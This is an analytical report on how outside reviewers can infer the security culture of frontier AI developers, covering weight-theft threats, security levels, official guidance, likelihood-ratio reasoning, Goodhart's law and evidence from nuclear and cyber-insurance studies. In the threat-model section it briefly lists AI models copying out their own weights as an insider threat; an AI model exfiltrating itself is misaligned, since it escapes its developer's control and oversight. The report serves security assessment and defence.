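# Organizational indicators of security culture at frontier AI developers

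## What security culture is, and why a reviewer looks for signs of it

Security culture is the set of shared habits, priorities and beliefs that shape how people in an organization treat security when it delays their work by a day, leads to an argument with a manager or slows an experiment. Nuclear regulators have used the term for about two decades. Security culture now also matters at frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments, auditors, insurers and independent raters have reasons to ask whether such a company can protect its models from theft and sabotage. A reviewer, meaning anyone outside the developer's management who must judge this, can rarely watch the defences at work and so has to rely on indicators, which are observable facts about the organization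 that serve as evidence of what outsiders cannot observe directly.

### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the usage rules and monitoring that the developer applies to its own service. A developer also holds research secrets, such as training methods and unpublished results, and encryption cannot stop an employee from remembering some of these and taking them elsewhere. The integrity of training is also a target, because an intruder who can alter the training data or code may change how the finished model behaves without stealing anything.

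Developers' published security commitments focus on protecting model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies on severe risks. Eleven include measures to keep unauthorized people away from model weights; the exception is the policy of the South Korean company Naver. These are written commitments, which are weak evidence of what a company does in practice.

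The attackers differ widely in their resources. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, describes two kinds. An outside attacker who does not work for a state is roughly a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and existing attack infrastructure, but no foothold in the company. Insider threats include senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have got themselves hired, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights.

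Nation-states are the hardest attackers to defend against. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways of raising security at AI developers, from self-regulation to legally binding standards. It credits only the binding standards with defending against nation-state threats.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by an earlier RAND team led by Sella Nevo, set out the five security levels that much of the field uses. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops routine operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, most of them run by states, and level 5 stops those institutions' top-priority operations.

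### Posture, controls and culture

RAND's levels are a scale of security posture, which is how well an organization's defences would withstand a given attacker. Posture must always be described relative to a particular attacker, because defences that stop a criminal gang may not slow an intelligence service.

A control is a specific defensive measure. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends many controls, including encrypting stored weights, giving each person the least access that their job requires, and making security-critical operations depend on two or more administrators acting together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes "key control indicators", which are measurable signals of a control's effectiveness, each with a threshold that the developer must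 meet once its models reach a given level of risk. An indicator of culture, by contrast, is evidence about the people who operate the control or find a way round it.

Official bodies define security culture in slightly different ways that matter to a reviewer. CPNI's *Security culture*, from the British government's former centre for protecting national infrastructure, defines it as the shared values that determine how people are expected to think about security. The NCSC's *Cyber security culture principles*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in June 2025, define it as the "collective understanding of what is normal and valued" at work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology, counts only characteristics, attitudes and behaviours that support nuclear security, which makes a bad security culture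 close to a contradiction in terms. The definition at the head of this section allows for poor cultures as well as good ones. It includes the condition about cost because an observer learns very little from security that requires no sacrifice from anyone.

Security culture resembles safety culture. The HAEA's *Security culture*, a guideline from Hungary's nuclear regulator, defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that give plant safety issues the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. The same definition would work for security if "security" replaced "safety". But safety deals largely with accidents, while nuclear security, in the IAEA's definition, deals with criminal or intentional unauthorized acts, and so with an adversary who studies the defences and picks the weak spot. According to the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture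 in Facilities and Activities* (2017), most nuclear workers now accept safety as their own business, but their attitudes to security range from ownership through mere compliance and apathy to avoidance, where people regard security as unnecessary or even harmful. The gap between safety and security may be wider in AI, because "safety" there usually refers to what a model does, so a company could test its models conscientiously for dangerous behaviour and still be careless about who can copy them.

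### Three layers, of which outsiders see the upper two

The standard account of why culture is hard to see comes from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who, as the IAEA relates it, divides culture into three layers. Artefacts are what an observer can see or hear, such as equipment, documents, work processes and behaviour. Espoused values are the principles that leaders say they believe in. The deepest layer consists of assumptions so familiar that members of the organization no longer discuss them and may not be aware of holding them. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of a culture and holds that the other layers can be understood only through them. The IAEA's own model rests on the assumptions that a credible threat exists and that security is important.

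At an AI developer, the artefacts include job advertisements, the organization chart, the terms of a programme for reporting flaws, and how people behave when a colleague asks to borrow a password. The espoused values are in the published safety policy and the chief executive's interviews. The assumption might be "nobody would bother to steal this" or "the launch date always wins". No company publishes such an assumption, and a survey might not reveal it either.

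An outside reviewer can see only part of even the top layer, such as the job advertisement but not the borrowed password, and the company chooses most of what it shows. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of the defences would help an attacker. The European Commission's chapter therefore lets developers cut material from the public summaries of their safety documents where publishing it would undermine the protections.

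### Two invented firms

Suppose a developer, Alder, encrypts its model weights, requires two administrators to approve any export, and logs every access. Its researchers work under launch deadlines, and they have learned that a friendly colleague will approve a request in seconds without reading it. One team keeps an unofficial copy of a recent model on a less protected cluster because the approved cluster is slow. The security staff know about the copy and have done nothing about it.

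A second developer, Birch, has much less security tooling. Its weights are in ordinary cloud storage that most engineers can open, and nobody monitors downloads. But the engineers report odd login prompts within minutes and refuse to share credentials. Last spring they held up a training run for two days because of an unexplained change to a data file.

Alder has better controls than Birch but a worse culture, and which firm has the better security posture depends on the attacker. A criminal who doesn't know about Alder's shortcuts may well fail against its encryption and approvals, but could steal everything from Birch by fooling one engineer once. A disloyal employee at Alder, or an intruder using an employee's account, can exploit the friendly colleague or the unofficial copy. An intelligence service that badly wanted the weights would probably get them from either firm. Good habits therefore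 do not make up for missing controls, and Alder's list of controls overstates what the firm can withstand.

Alder's problem is common. *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures*, a trade-press account of the British guidance in Computer Weekly, gives the example of staff who take confidential files home on a USB stick. Telling them to stop achieves little if the cause is pressure to finish work at weekends. Unwritten rules about which shortcuts are acceptable and when the security team overlooks violations can make the written rules nearly pointless.

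Birch shows that the definition leaves unclear whose habits count. Its engineers are vigilant even when it makes their work harder, yet somebody at Birch put other priorities ahead of security and decided not to pay for monitoring. The IAEA cautions that an organization's culture is seldom uniform and tells assessors to look for subcultures, above all for differences between security staff and everyone else. At an AI developer, the important divide may be between the engineers and the executives who set budgets and launch dates, and a single verdict of "good" or "bad" would hide it.

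A reviewer with only public documents would probably prefer Alder, because it can truthfully publish an impressive list of measures, while almost none of Birch's strengths are visible to the public.

### How official guidance turns culture into things to look at

The nuclear industry has gone furthest in breaking security culture down into individual items. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material gives it a legal reason to do so. Security culture is one of the convention's twelve principles, which have bound states that are parties to the amendment since 2016. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008) set out the basic concept. According to *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024), the IAEA's model has 30 characteristics, illustrated by 120 indicators. Seventeen of the characteristics concern management systems, eight the behaviour of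 leaders and five the behaviour of staff.

The 2017 self-assessment guide lists indicators for each. An outsider could determine very few of them. Some can be checked against records, such as whether a computer security function exists with funding and staff, or whether absence from security training is low. Others depend on people's opinions, such as whether security has a respected status in the organization, or whether the procedures are seen as an excessive burden. Another indicator is whether top managers visit security posts, especially at night and on weekends.

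The IAEA's method assumes that assessors have inside access to the organization. After building support among staff and drafting a plan, an assessment team gathers data through surveys, interviews, document review and direct observation. The team compares the results and grades them red, yellow or green, because the agency thinks precise scores could mislead. It then works with management on a plan of action. Participation is voluntary and answers are confidential, because otherwise people would not be frank.

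Two worked examples in the guide show that an indicator alone doesn't identify the cause of a problem. In the first, many employees disagree that security is a clearly recognized value in their organization. The assessment team considers four possible causes: poor communication, inadequate training, low budget priority and promotions that ignore security performance. It settles on communication and promotions only after conducting interviews, reviewing documents and talking with managers. In the second example, employees are split over the same statement, and the team identifies poor communication and senior managers who fail to set an example. Exempting senior people from tedious access checks, for instance, can send the wrong message. Responses to the same survey question thus had different sets of causes, and the teams needed inside access to identify them. The IAEA acknowledges that indicators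 "cannot reveal underlying attitudes" and that people behave differently when someone is watching.

The agency accepts that a regulator could use the same method, but it expects that organizations will usually assess themselves because nuclear security is so confidential. This is awkward for a reviewer of AI companies, because the best-developed method for judging a security culture depends mainly on sources that the reviewer does not have.

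The British guidance is looser. The NCSC describes its six principles as desirable end-states and leaves each organization to decide how to reach them. In these end-states, security helps people do their jobs, staff feel safe reporting problems, the organization adapts as threats change, social norms favour secure behaviour, leaders answer for the effect of their own conduct, and the rules are clear and usable. NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025), a one-page diagram, places trust, values, attitudes and expectations among the foundations of security culture. An outsider could count hardly any of this. Kate R's *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the post that launched the principles, called on specialists to introduce new tools and ways of assessing culture, which suggests that the NCSC does not regard the measurement problem as solved.

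Only the EU code was written for AI developers. Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's chapter, companies that sign promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to see that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Theft of weights belongs under that heading, but the measure is about risk in general and not about security alone. It offers seven examples of indicators:

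- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- those who assess risk have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and keep their assessments unbiased;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework;
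- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true.

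These seven examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory need not show all of them. Some are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can look for a whistleblower policy on a company's website, and a case of retaliation may become known if the person affected speaks publicly. The survey results and the use of reporting channels stay inside the company. The EU's AI Office can request records of how a signatory manages risk, so it may see more than an independent rater does, although these records are still artefacts.

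### The signs that reach outsiders

The signs that remain available to an outside reviewer fall into four groups. A sign's strength as evidence depends on how much more often it appears at developers with good security than at those with poor security.

Resources are the people and money a developer devotes to security. The IAEA includes adequate investment among its indicators, and under Measure 8.2 of the EU code, senior management oversees the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for risk. Headcount is the easiest of these for outsiders to estimate.

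Authority concerns whether security staff can prevail in a disagreement. One outward sign is the reporting line of the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. The other is stop authority, the power to halt or delay work on security grounds. Alder's security staff may formally have had this power, but they knew about the unofficial copy and did nothing about it.

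Developers show openness to outsiders mainly through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who find and report security flaws under published rules. The Frontier Model Forum recommends bounties as a way to find weaknesses, so they are primarily a security control, and their link to culture is an inference. The closest support for that inference in the nuclear guidance is the IAEA's list of the causes of complacency, which includes a lack of external feedback on security performance.

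The treatment of staff who object is the family of indicators with the strongest support in official guidance. It covers speak-up channels, which let employees take a concern to someone other than their own manager, and retaliation against those who use them. It is also the family closest to the definition of security culture, because an objection forces managers to choose, sometimes in public, between security and whatever the objection is delaying.

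## What makes a sign informative

Suppose a developer announces that its security team has doubled. A reviewer can treat this as evidence that the model weights are hard to steal only if three things are true. The team must really have doubled. Large security teams must be more common at developers with good security than at other developers. And this must remain true once developers know that reviewers count security staff and can hire or relabel people to raise the count.

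The first premise can easily fail, because a company is often the only source of facts about itself. MORSECORP, a contractor to the US Army and Air Force, graded its own compliance with a list of federal security controls on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

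An outside certificate is informative only if the certifier actually checked the company's security. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower has accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for two widely used security certifications and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The American Bazaar reported that Delve called the accusations misleading, and they remain unproven. If they are true, anyone who relied on those certificates was wrong to assume that the auditors had properly checked the evidence.

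### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The second premise is about frequencies, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how strong a conclusion it can support. Suppose that 30% of developers are adequately secure against a particular attacker. This is the base rate, meaning how common a condition is before we consider evidence about a particular case. Suppose also that 80% of the adequately secure developers show a certain sign, as do 40% of the others.

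Out of 100 developers, 30 are adequately secure, and 24 of those show the sign. Of the 70 that are inadequately secure, 28 show it. So 52 developers show the sign, and 24 of them, about 46%, are adequately secure. The sign raises the probability of adequate security from 30% to 46%, so a developer that shows it is still more likely than not to be inadequately secure.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the sign. It is the sign's frequency where security is good divided by its frequency where security is poor, here 80/40 = 2. A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information. The ratio works directly on odds:

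odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before seeing the sign are 30 to 70, or 3/7. Doubling them gives 6/7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 46%. A second sign would multiply the odds again, but only to the extent that it adds information the first did not.

If the sign becomes fashionable, so that 95% of adequate developers and 85% of inadequate ones show it, the ratio falls to about 1.12 and the sign raises the probability of adequacy to only about 32%. Even if every adequate developer showed the sign, the ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.18, because so many inadequate developers show it too.

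The absence of the sign, by contrast, is equally informative in both cases. In the first, 20% of adequate developers and 60% of the others lack it; in the second, 5% and 15% do. Both give a ratio of one third and lower the probability that a developer is adequate to 12.5%. So a reviewer learns little from the presence of a practice that nearly every developer has adopted, but can still learn a good deal from its absence.

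The base rate depends on the attacker. If "adequate" means meeting the highest of RAND's five levels, which requires stopping a state's top-priority operation, perhaps only 2% of developers qualify (again an invented figure). The original sign, with its ratio of 2, would raise the probability to about 4%. A reviewer worried about intelligence services should therefore expect very little from any single good sign.

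### Why bad signs can say more, and when they do not

Suppose that 5% of developers with adequate security and 25% of the others show an adverse sign, such as credible evidence that managers punished someone for reporting a security problem. The ratio is 0.2, so seeing the sign divides the odds of adequate security by five and lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%. This is a larger change in the odds than the doubling produced by the good sign.

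Bad signs can be more informative than good ones for two reasons. First, a sign that is very rare at well-secured developers can be many times more common at poorly secured ones, which is impossible for a sign that is common everywhere. Second, a poorly secured developer has an incentive to imitate its rivals' good signs, but no developer adopts a bad sign to impress anyone, so bad signs are less likely to be faked.

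The drawback is that few developers show the adverse sign, only 19 in 100 with these figures. For the other 81, the probability of adequate security rises to about 35%, so a reviewer who looks for the sign and doesn't find it learns little.

A bad sign is also uninformative if good developers show it just as often. The comparison depends on how often the sign *reaches the reviewer*, which may differ a lot from how often the underlying trouble occurs. A developer that encourages staff to object will have more objections on file than one where people have given up objecting. Journalists also write more about famous companies. A careful developer that records its failures and lets outsiders see them can easily look worse than a careless one.

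### Costly signals

How informative a good sign is depends largely on how hard it would be for a poorly secured developer to copy. Spence (1973) worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* for job applicants, whose productivity an employer cannot observe before hiring them.

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education of level y costs the less productive applicants y in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\* and a wage of 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1. Less productive applicants will not get that much education if y\* is above 1. More productive applicants will if y\*/2 is below 1, that is, if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly,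 even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups would get the education and the employer could not tell them apart.

Under Spence's condition, a sign is informative only if it costs less to those who have the hidden quality, so expense alone is not enough. A rich, careless developer pays the same price for a famous, expensive security product as a rich, careful one, so buying it does not show which kind a developer is. A developer gives a more informative sign if it invites an independent team to try to steal its weights and promises to send the results to a regulator. Careful and careless developers pay the same fee for this test, but the careless one also expects a humiliating report.

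Spence's job market differs from AI security in two ways. Employers eventually find out how productive their recruits are and correct their beliefs, whereas a reviewer may never learn whether a developer's defences would have held. On the other hand, Spence assumes that applicants enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty, but an AI developer deals with the same regulators and customers year after year. A lie could therefore damage the developer's reputation, provided that someone eventually catches it.

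A sign that is too easy to obtain can even be more common among organizations that lack the quality it is meant to show. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, let approved sites display its seal. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, checked more than 500,000 popular sites against ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor, which rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, attributes this to certification without substantial verification, which attracted sites that were less trustworthy than average.

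TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This shows that earning a seal took some effort, but not that it took more effort for bad sites. A better defence might be that the seal certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor rated the safety of sites. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of general trustworthiness would have done better to treat it as a sign of untrustworthiness.

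### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law threatens the third premise, that a sign keeps its meaning once developers know reviewers use it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

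In a phishing exercise, for example, a company sends its own staff fake versions of the emails that attackers use to steal passwords, and counts how many people click. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a low click rate taken alone can create a false sense of security, because it may only mean that the emails were too easy to spot, had little to do with the recipients' work or resembled an earlier exercise.

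Now imagine that a regulator starts ranking AI developers by click rate. Manheim and Garrabrant have divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes, and the ranking could suffer from all of them:

- *Regressional*: the sign and the goal match imperfectly, so the developer at the top of the ranking probably owes some of its position to luck.
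- *Extremal*: the relationship changes at extreme values. A fall from 20% to 10% may well reflect more careful staff, but a rate of zero more likely reflects feeble emails.
- *Causal*: pushing on the sign does not move the goal. Staff who have learned to recognize the exercise are not necessarily any better at recognizing a spy on the telephone.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the measure. A security manager whose bonus depends on the click rate can choose easy emails.

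In the adversarial case the exercise has turned into symbolic adoption, a practice kept up for appearance without changing how anyone works.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. A reviewer who rewards long security policies will probably just get longer policies, which is the weak form. Rewarding low counts of reported incidents risks the strong form, because it gives an engineer who notices a strange login a reason to keep quiet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form appears depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal. Roughly, if very large gaps are not very rare, the highest scores increasingly come from the gap rather than from progress toward the goal, and chasing them can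 backfire. Nobody has measured such gaps for AI developers' security, so the theorem gives a reason for caution but can't predict which form a particular indicator will produce.

### Why a clean record is ambiguous

Signs of security culture are useful because a simpler measure, the number of known thefts, may be incomplete. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice.

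*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Half of all intruders had been inside for more than 14 days before anyone found them. For espionage, and for cases of North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, the median was 122 days. Intruders using one espionage backdoor went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Organizations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim who finds such an intruder may be unable to reconstruct how they got in or how far they went. In 48% of the investigations, the first evidence did not come from the victim's own detection. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found, which may well have lasted longest.

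The MORSECORP case shows that a lack of reported breaches can be weak evidence of good security. The outside audit found that the company had not implemented 78% of the required measures, yet the settlement mentions no breach, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* points out. The company may not have been attacked, or it may have failed to notice a breach.

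Developers that look harder for thefts find more of them, and those with better habits may disclose more of what they find. Suppose, again with invented figures, that thieves succeed in a given year at 10% of developers with adequate security and 30% of those without it. If the adequate developers detect and disclose 90% of thefts and the inadequate ones 30%, the reviewer hears of a theft at 9% of each group. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so neither a disclosed theft nor the absence of one helps the reviewer tell which kind of developer this is, even though thefts are three times as common at the inadequate ones.

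When an intrusion could be consistent with either a strong or a weak security culture, details of the incident can help distinguish between them. A developer that found the intrusion itself within a day has shown an ability to detect intrusions that a developer that learned of it from a journalist has not.

### Signs that cause security and signs that accompany it

Some signs contribute to security directly. Other things being equal, more people watching the logs will catch more intruders. Other signs correlate with security only because both have the same cause, most likely company size. Large companies have the money for good defences, and they also have compliance departments, published policies and a formally titled security chief.

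An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose that 50 of 100 large developers and 10 of 100 small ones are adequately secure, so the base rate is again 30%. Suppose also that 90% of large developers and 20% of small ones publish a security policy, and that within each size group the policy has no connection with security. Of the 110 developers with a policy, 47 are adequately secure, or about 43%. This is higher than the base rate only because large developers are more likely both to be secure and to publish a policy. A reviewer who already knows that a developer is large should put the probability at 50% with or without the policy. A sign that is informative across the whole economy may therefore be useless for telling one frontier developer from another, if nearly all of them are large and rich.

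A reviewer can use a sign that accompanies security without causing it to predict security, as long as the reviewer doesn't know the common cause and nobody tries to acquire the sign for its own sake. But such a sign is a bad basis for a rule. If a regulator required small developers to publish policies, they would have policies but no better defences, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

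Common causes can also hide a real benefit. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found that among 993 Israeli firms, those with more precautions reported more incidents. Many firms buy protection after an attack, and attackers prefer larger firms, which have more protection. Once the researchers accounted for timing and for how attractive each firm was as a target, more precautions went with fewer incidents. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, describe the same reversal as a general problem in research on cyber risk, where simple statistics can make security spending look like a cause of break-ins. A reviewer who compares two AI developers by their staff numbers and known incidents could draw the same wrong conclusion.

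### Can anyone know the ratios?

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody has real figures to put in the formula, and every percentage in the worked examples is invented. The number of developers is also small. METR's comparison of safety policies covered twelve companies. If four of twelve developers were adequately secure, and three of those four and three of the other eight showed some sign, the ratio would be 2. If one adequate developer had behaved differently, it would be 1.3 or 2.7. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing which four are adequate, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. Figures from other industries help less than they might because, as Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues note, organizations long considered data on their security posture, incidents and losses too sensitive to share. They describe cryptographic methods that let a group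 of organizations compute joint statistics without revealing their own data. Those methods could help an industry with thousands of firms, but twelve developers would still be a small sample.

The objection rules out any claim to a precise probability. It weakens the ranking of signs much less, because that ranking does not depend on the base rate. The table applies the three invented likelihood ratios to three different starting probabilities.

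| Base rate of adequate security | After a good sign few poor developers can copy (ratio 2) | After a good sign nearly everyone shows (ratio 1.12) | After the adverse sign (ratio 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 30% | 46% | 32% | 8% |
| 60% | 75% | 63% | 23% |

Reviewers who disagree completely about the state of the industry can still agree on which column should change their estimates most. They need to estimate the ratios, but a rough estimate will often do, and they can make one by asking how easily a badly secured developer could show the sign and how often a well-secured one would fail to. They can also work with ranges. As the share of inadequate developers showing the first sign rises from 30% to 60%, the probability that a developer showing it is adequate falls from 53% to 36%, and the sign counts modestly in the developer's favour across that range.

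This works for large differences between signs. It cannot distinguish a sign with a ratio of 1.5 from one with a ratio of 1.7, and it does not help when reasonable people disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 1, as they may with a disclosed theft.

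## What studies of other organizations have found

Nobody can yet calculate likelihood ratios for AI developers, but other industries have enough organizations, accidents and break-ins for researchers to test some of the same signs. Some compare what employees think of their organization with its record of accidents or break-ins. Others compare specific practices, such as how quickly a firm installs security updates, with its record of break-ins.

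### Culture surveys at nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) directly tested a culture survey of staff at 63 American nuclear power sites, 97% of the country's operating plants. In the summer of 2010, 6,333 randomly chosen employees and long-term contractors were invited to rate statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 2,876 sets of answers, about 46 per site, and used each site's average as its culture score.

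They then compared the scores with eleven measures of performance, some from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and some from the industry's own institute. The table gives the correlations for the year of the survey and the year after. A negative correlation means sites with better scores tended to have less of the problem measured, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

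| Problem | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that pointed to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that the site was not resolving | −0.23 | −0.26* |
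| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The same-year figures cannot show which came first, employees' views of their plant or its performance. The survey ran from June to August, when part of the 2010 record already existed, and employees who had just been through two emergency shutdowns may have rated their plant lower because of them. The next-year figures avoid this problem, but a plant that performs badly one year may well do so the next, and the researchers did not test whether the survey predicted 2011 performance any better than the 2010 record alone.

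Morrow and colleagues conclude that the same-year relationships were stronger and more consistent. The overall scores offer little support for this, since six of the same-year correlations and seven of the next-year correlations are significant. A second analysis, which used the survey's nine themes together to explain each outcome, fits the conclusion better. With nine themes and 63 sites, the themes would appear to explain about 15% of the variation by chance alone. After the standard correction for this, they explained 39% of the next-year variation in concerns taken to the NRC and 15% for chemical impurities, but only 6% for emergency shutdowns and none for the broad count of inspection findings.

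A correlation of −0.3, typical of the table, is modest evidence. If scores and performance both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a site in the better half on culture has about a 60% chance of being in the better half on performance, compared with 40% for a site in the worse half, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Finding even this correlation took random samples of staff at nearly every plant in the country, which a reviewer of AI companies is unlikely to have.

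Answers to some questions were much more closely related to performance than others. Nearly everyone agreed strongly with statements about their own duty to raise concerns (the average was 6.54 out of 7), and these answers had little connection with performance. A theme that included whether personnel promptly report problems had a stronger connection. Sites that scored lower on it tended to have more concerns reported to the NRC in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Someone who can ask an AI developer's staff a few questions would probably learn more by asking what their colleagues do than what they themselves believe.

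Research in other industries gives similar figures. In the meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues cite, correlations between safety surveys and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. Correlations with employees' own reports of safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but these may be inflated because the same people answered both sets of questions. Studies over time are less encouraging. Neal and Griffin (2006), also summarized in the nuclear study, followed work groups for five years. Groups that thought their organization valued safety were more motivated to work safely, and that motivation influenced their behaviour. Safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but the groups' opinions of how much their organization valued safety did not.

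### Forecasting break-ins from outside

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast break-ins using only data that outsiders could collect over the internet. Some of their 258 measurements recorded poor administration, such as websites whose security certificates browsers do not trust, or mail servers that forward messages from anyone. Most of the others tracked spam, phishing and hostile scanning from the organization's own addresses, which suggests that outsiders already control some of its machines. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the earlier part of more than 1,000 incident reports from 2013 and 2014, then tested it on the later part.

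At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of those that did not. The data contained fewer than 1,000 victims among nearly three million networks. If there were 1,000 victims among 2.9 million networks, the model would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 290,000, so only about one in 320 flagged organizations would have a reported incident.

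The base rate in that calculation is surely too low, because most organizations do not announce their break-ins. Other sources give higher rates. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a frequency of about 1.5% for data breaches at information firms. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, puts the share of organizations with a cyber event in one year at 9.6%. The next table assumes that the model's error rates are the same at each of these base rates.

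| Base rate of incidents | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (Liu and colleagues' data) | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 1.5% (information firms) | 12% | 0.2% |
| 9.6% (Marsh McLennan) | 49% | 1.2% |

Even at the highest base rate, a flagged organization has about an even chance of getting through the year without an incident. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not enough to reach a conclusion. The absence of a flag seems more reassuring, but only about the kinds of incident in the data.

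The error rates may not hold for large companies. Liu and colleagues drew their non-victims at random from all the world's registered networks, many of them presumably small and obscure. Their model, which used network size as an input, could have done well partly by recognizing large, prominent networks. That would not help it distinguish victims from non-victims among a dozen famous companies.

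The researchers also tested the model with each group of measurements separately. Misconfigurations alone gave the worst forecasts, although they improved the forecasts considerably when added to the other groups. The best single group measured how severe periods of malicious traffic were, how long they lasted and how often they recurred. The researchers suggest that an organization's people and processes have the most predictive power because they change more slowly than the threats it faces. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, outsiders can learn about a company's security habits by measuring how quickly it cleans up its network.

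Most of the incidents were very different from the theft of model weights. In the largest of the three incident databases, 368 of roughly 700 relevant reports concerned attacks on web applications and 16 concerned espionage. The researchers left out deliberate misuse by insiders, and they warn that their method does not aim to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives.

### What insurers' claims records show

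Insurers and brokers learn of incidents that never become public, and they ask customers about their security before selling them cover. Marsh McLennan compared organizations' answers to its questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate among organizations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a company's systems (known as hardening).

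Because 96% of organizations answered "yes", that answer does little to distinguish between them. If the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the same organizations, the rate was about 8% among those that said "yes" and 45% among those that said "no". The likelihood ratio for getting through the year without an incident is therefore only about 1.2 for a "yes" and about 0.13 for a "no". The figure for "no" may be based on very few organizations. The report gives no sample size, but with 500 respondents, only 20 would have answered "no".

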